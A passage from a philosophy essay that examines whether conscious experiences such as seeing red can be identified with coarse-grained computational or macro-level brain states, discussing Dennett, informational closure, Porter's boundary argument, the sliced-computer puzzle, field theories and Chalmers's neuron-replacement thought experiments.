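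The clock's version of the lamp program fails this test. An observer needs a list of whether each minute means "on" or "off" to read the lamp's states from the clock. The list takes one bit per minute, the same as writing down the lamp's states directly, so the clock contributes nothing. The lamp itself has a short rule that covers every run.

But Dennett's account doesn't always pick out a single pattern. One observer might prefer a simple description of the dots with many exceptions, and another a complicated description with few. Dennett thought that both patterns could be real and that there need be no further fact about which is correct. This is plausible for beliefs, where two good interpretations of someone's behaviour can differ slightly. It is harder to accept that a person's V could be "red" in one pattern and "orange" in an equally good one, with no fact about how the tomato looks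 to them. Dennett was willing to accept this indeterminacy about experience, but most people who believe in qualia are not.

Dennett also indicated, in a review of a book by Terrence Deacon, that he had changed his mind about part of his computationalism. *Questioning Computationalism* points to this review, which is too short to make clear how much he gave up. Other philosophers doubt that computational patterns belong to the brain at all. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, posted on The Brains Blog by the philosopher who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accuses Egan of confusing computational models with the systems they describe, which she denies.

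### What closure settles

Informational closure offers a stricter test than compression. The device below resembles examples that Oron Shagrir and other philosophers have used to argue that computation is ambiguous. Each of its two inputs can be low, medium or high, and so can its output:

| First input | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | medium | medium |
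| Medium | medium | medium | medium |
| High | medium | medium | high |

There are three ways to merge two of the voltage ranges. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, it is an OR gate, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. In both cases the merged inputs determine the merged output, so measuring the exact voltages would not improve a prediction of that output.

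Merging low with high doesn't work. Two low inputs give a low output, but one low and one high input give a medium output. Someone who couldn't tell low from high could not predict whether the output would be low or medium. An engineer might have reasons to use this grouping, but it would still have no law of its own.

So closure does not depend on an observer's interests. Anyone who studied the device, whatever their language or purposes, would find that the first two groupings work and the third doesn't. The observer still has to make some choices, such as which quantities to measure, how long a time step to use, and how much error to tolerate. Ma and Kanai answer similar worries by pointing out that such choices lead to predictions, which interventions can prove wrong.

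But closure doesn't show whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate, because it is one under each grouping of the voltages. The two groupings aren't relabellings of each other, since a medium voltage counts as 0 in one and 1 in the other. Ma and Kanai likewise say that their two requirements rule out candidates but don't select the organisation that matters for consciousness.

How much of a problem this is depends on the role closure plays in a theory. If closure is the mark of consciousness, the theory needs an extra rule, such as integrated information theory's rule for choosing a grain. The identity claim doesn't need one, because a system can have several real macro variables at once. A gas has a temperature, a density and a pressure, and physicists can study its temperature without ruling out the other two. Similarly, a brain could have many closed variables, of which only V matched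 how colours look. V would then be identified by its match with experience, and its closure would show that it was not an artefact of somebody's description. But a defender would still have to explain why there is something it is like for V to be "red" when there is nothing it is like for most other closed variables to have their values.

### The argument from exact boundaries

Mitchell Porter, who argued that no arrangement of colourless particles could be an experience of green, has a separate argument against coarse-grained states:

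1. Coarse-grained states have vague boundaries.
2. Whether an experience exists is never vague.
3. Therefore, an experience is not a coarse-grained state, and its physical basis must be exact.

Porter compares computational states to chairs. People who know everything about an object can still disagree about whether it is a chair, and there may be no fact that settles it. Similarly, a good transistor is clearly at 0 or 1 nearly all the time, but there may be no fact about which state a messy or unreliable one is in. To illustrate an exact alternative, he imagines that consciousness is a property of a single knotted loop of magnetic flux winding through the cortex. How the loop is knotted doesn't depend on where anyone draws a boundary. He doesn't think this theory is likely to be true, and he admits that the knot and the experience would still be two different properties.

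A coarse-grained variable can have an exact definition. Examples are the number of molecules in a chamber, or a variable V that is "red" whenever certain neurons fire more than 30 times a second on average. Porter's main objection is that the exact boundary would be arbitrary, since nothing in nature seems to favour 30 over 30.1.

Sometimes, though, a system's own dynamics favour a particular boundary. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate

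dx/dt = x − x³

If x starts above 0, it moves towards 1, and if it starts below 0, it moves towards −1. The boundary between the two groups of states is exactly 0, and it comes from the equation, not from the person describing it. In a noisy system like a brain, a state slightly above 0 would sometimes end up at −1. The groups would then be only approximately closed, and the boundary would become a narrow zone where either outcome was possible. So closure can make the boundary much less arbitrary, but it probably can't make it perfectly sharp.

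The other reply is that experience is sometimes vague too. People often can't say when they fell asleep or when they came round from an anaesthetic. Porter could answer that not knowing the exact moment doesn't show that there wasn't one, and that an indistinct experience is still definitely an experience, just as a blurred photograph is definitely a photograph. Both answers are reasonable, but they only defend the second premise. Its main support is that people find it hard to imagine a state that is neither conscious nor unconscious. Introspection is a poor guide here, because someone who is barely conscious can't properly examine their own state.

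### Slicing a computer in two

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy raised a related problem in 2022 about how many experiences a system has. They imagine a computer whose logic gates run on flowing water. A thin barrier can slide into place and divide every gate and channel lengthwise, leaving two complete computers side by side, each running the original program. Removing the barrier makes them one computer again, and the amount of water stays the same throughout.

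Suppose the program is in pain. If inserting the barrier creates a second sufferer, an almost trivial physical change doubles the suffering, and ten barriers would produce eleven sufferers. If it doesn't, it is hard to explain why two computers in different cities would count as two sufferers.

Closure doesn't determine how many computers there are. As long as the two halves carry the same signals, the flow in each half predicts its own future even without the barrier, so one could say that there were two computers from the start, or as many as the water can be divided into. Rosas and colleagues count identical copies as separate closed levels with equivalent machines. There is therefore one experience if experiences correspond to machines, but many if they correspond to levels.

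This is more of a problem for theories of conscious subjects than for the claim that red is a value of V. If someone slides a partition into a tank of gas at 300 kelvin, the gas on both sides is still at 300 kelvin, and it would be strange to ask how many temperatures there are now. But how many subjects are in pain seems to matter morally. Theories that tie experience to biology have a similar difficulty. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the patient then has one stream of experience or two.

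### Experience in the hardware

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the electromagnetic field may provide natural boundaries that computation does not. On electromagnetic theories of consciousness, an experience is a pattern in the field that neurons produce. Some supporters of these theories are also panpsychists, who think everything physical is conscious to some degree. These panpsychists accept Lerchner's point about symbols but not his conclusion that digital computers lack experience. They think a computer may feel something, but that what it feels depends on the fields in its chips. If a language model reported seeing red, we would therefore learn little from the report about what its hardware experienced.

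Their main argument is that a law connecting physics with experience would have to apply everywhere in the universe. A law that derived a language model's variables from the fields in a chip would seem to need a list of voltage thresholds and the format in which the chip stores numbers. It would be extraordinary if the laws of nature included an engineering standard for number formats.

This is a good objection to a law that mentions number formats, but a law about closed variables wouldn't need to mention them. It could group together states that have the same consequences. Applying that rule to a chip would take an immense calculation, but a law can be simple even when its consequences are hard to work out. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, although nobody can write down a general formula for how three planets will move. The more serious difficulty is that the law would also have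 to specify which of the many closed levels counts.

The hardware view has its own problem with reports. Engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances in the field don't change any bits, so the field can vary without changing the program's output. If a person reported seeing red, an accurate digital simulation of their brain, including its electromagnetic field, would too, but on the hardware view its experience would probably be nothing like red. A comment published with *How to resist the fading qualia argument* objects that the two brains would form the same beliefs about their qualia, so it would be a surprising coincidence if only the biological brain were conscious.

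Supporters of field theories can answer that there is no coincidence in the biological brain, because the field affects the neurons and so helps to cause the report. But the simulated field helps to cause the simulation's report in a corresponding way. These supporters would have to say that a belief about red can have the same origin in the brain and the simulation, when described at the level of the program, yet be true in the brain and false in the simulation.

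Someone can think hardware matters without going this far. *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* concludes that the way present-day computers run programs should significantly reduce most people's confidence that such systems could be conscious. This conclusion leaves open which hardware details matter.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has the best-known argument that hardware does not matter in itself. Suppose that surgeons replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the original neuron would have, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain had no experience, there would be two possibilities:

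- The experience vanishes suddenly when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. This would be strange, because no single neuron seems important enough.
- The experience fades gradually. Halfway through, the person might be seeing a pale pink while sincerely insisting that the tomato looked bright red.

Chalmers finds the second possibility implausible because the person would be thinking clearly but badly wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the silicon brain would probably be conscious.

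A second thought experiment concerns a change in the quality of experience. Surgeons install a silicon copy of part of a person's visual system next to the original, with a switch that selects between them. If the copy produced blue where the original produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again. Yet the person would notice nothing, because the two circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain. Chalmers concludes that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences.

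Lerchner replies that neurons are living cells with chemical and hormonal roles, and that a chip which copies only their electrical firing removes the metabolism on which experience depends. On his view there is nothing mysterious about the loss of qualia, because the surgeons have removed their physical basis. This accounts for a person whose neurons have all been replaced. But a person with half their neurons replaced should presumably have lost some of their experience, and Lerchner still has to explain why they don't notice. Andreas Mogensen has tried to resist the argument by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity underlying it is holistic. If so, there might be no precise point at which experience ended, and it would not have to fade through a long series of weaker experiences. Porter assumes, on the contrary, that the existence of experience is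 always exact.

The thought experiment also depends on a suitable chip. If ATP and glial cells affect firing in ways that a copy of the neuron's electrical responses leaves out, the person's behaviour will change during the operation and the argument can't begin. The surgeons could add those influences to the chips. But if they had to keep adding detail until each chip matched its neuron molecule for molecule, the argument would show only that physical duplicates have the same experiences, which almost everybody accepts. It supports a level above physics only if a chip can leave out much of the neuron's physical detail and still preserve the behaviour. Neuroscientists have to find out by experiment whether this is possible, which is the question about closure again.

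Even with perfect chips, the argument gives no clear upper limit on the size of the parts being replaced. Surgeons could replace pairs of neurons, then groups of a thousand, and finally the whole brain with one enormous table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs. The behaviour would stay the same, but few people think that looking up answers in a table is enough for experience. Chalmers avoids the conclusion that the table would have experience by requiring the replacement to preserve the brain's fine-grained organisation. That restriction is sensible, but the unchanged behaviour doesn't justify it, so the choice of grain needs another justification.

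Success also would not establish that a quale is identical to anything in that organisation, because the result would fit equally well with Chalmers's own view that a law of nature connects the two.
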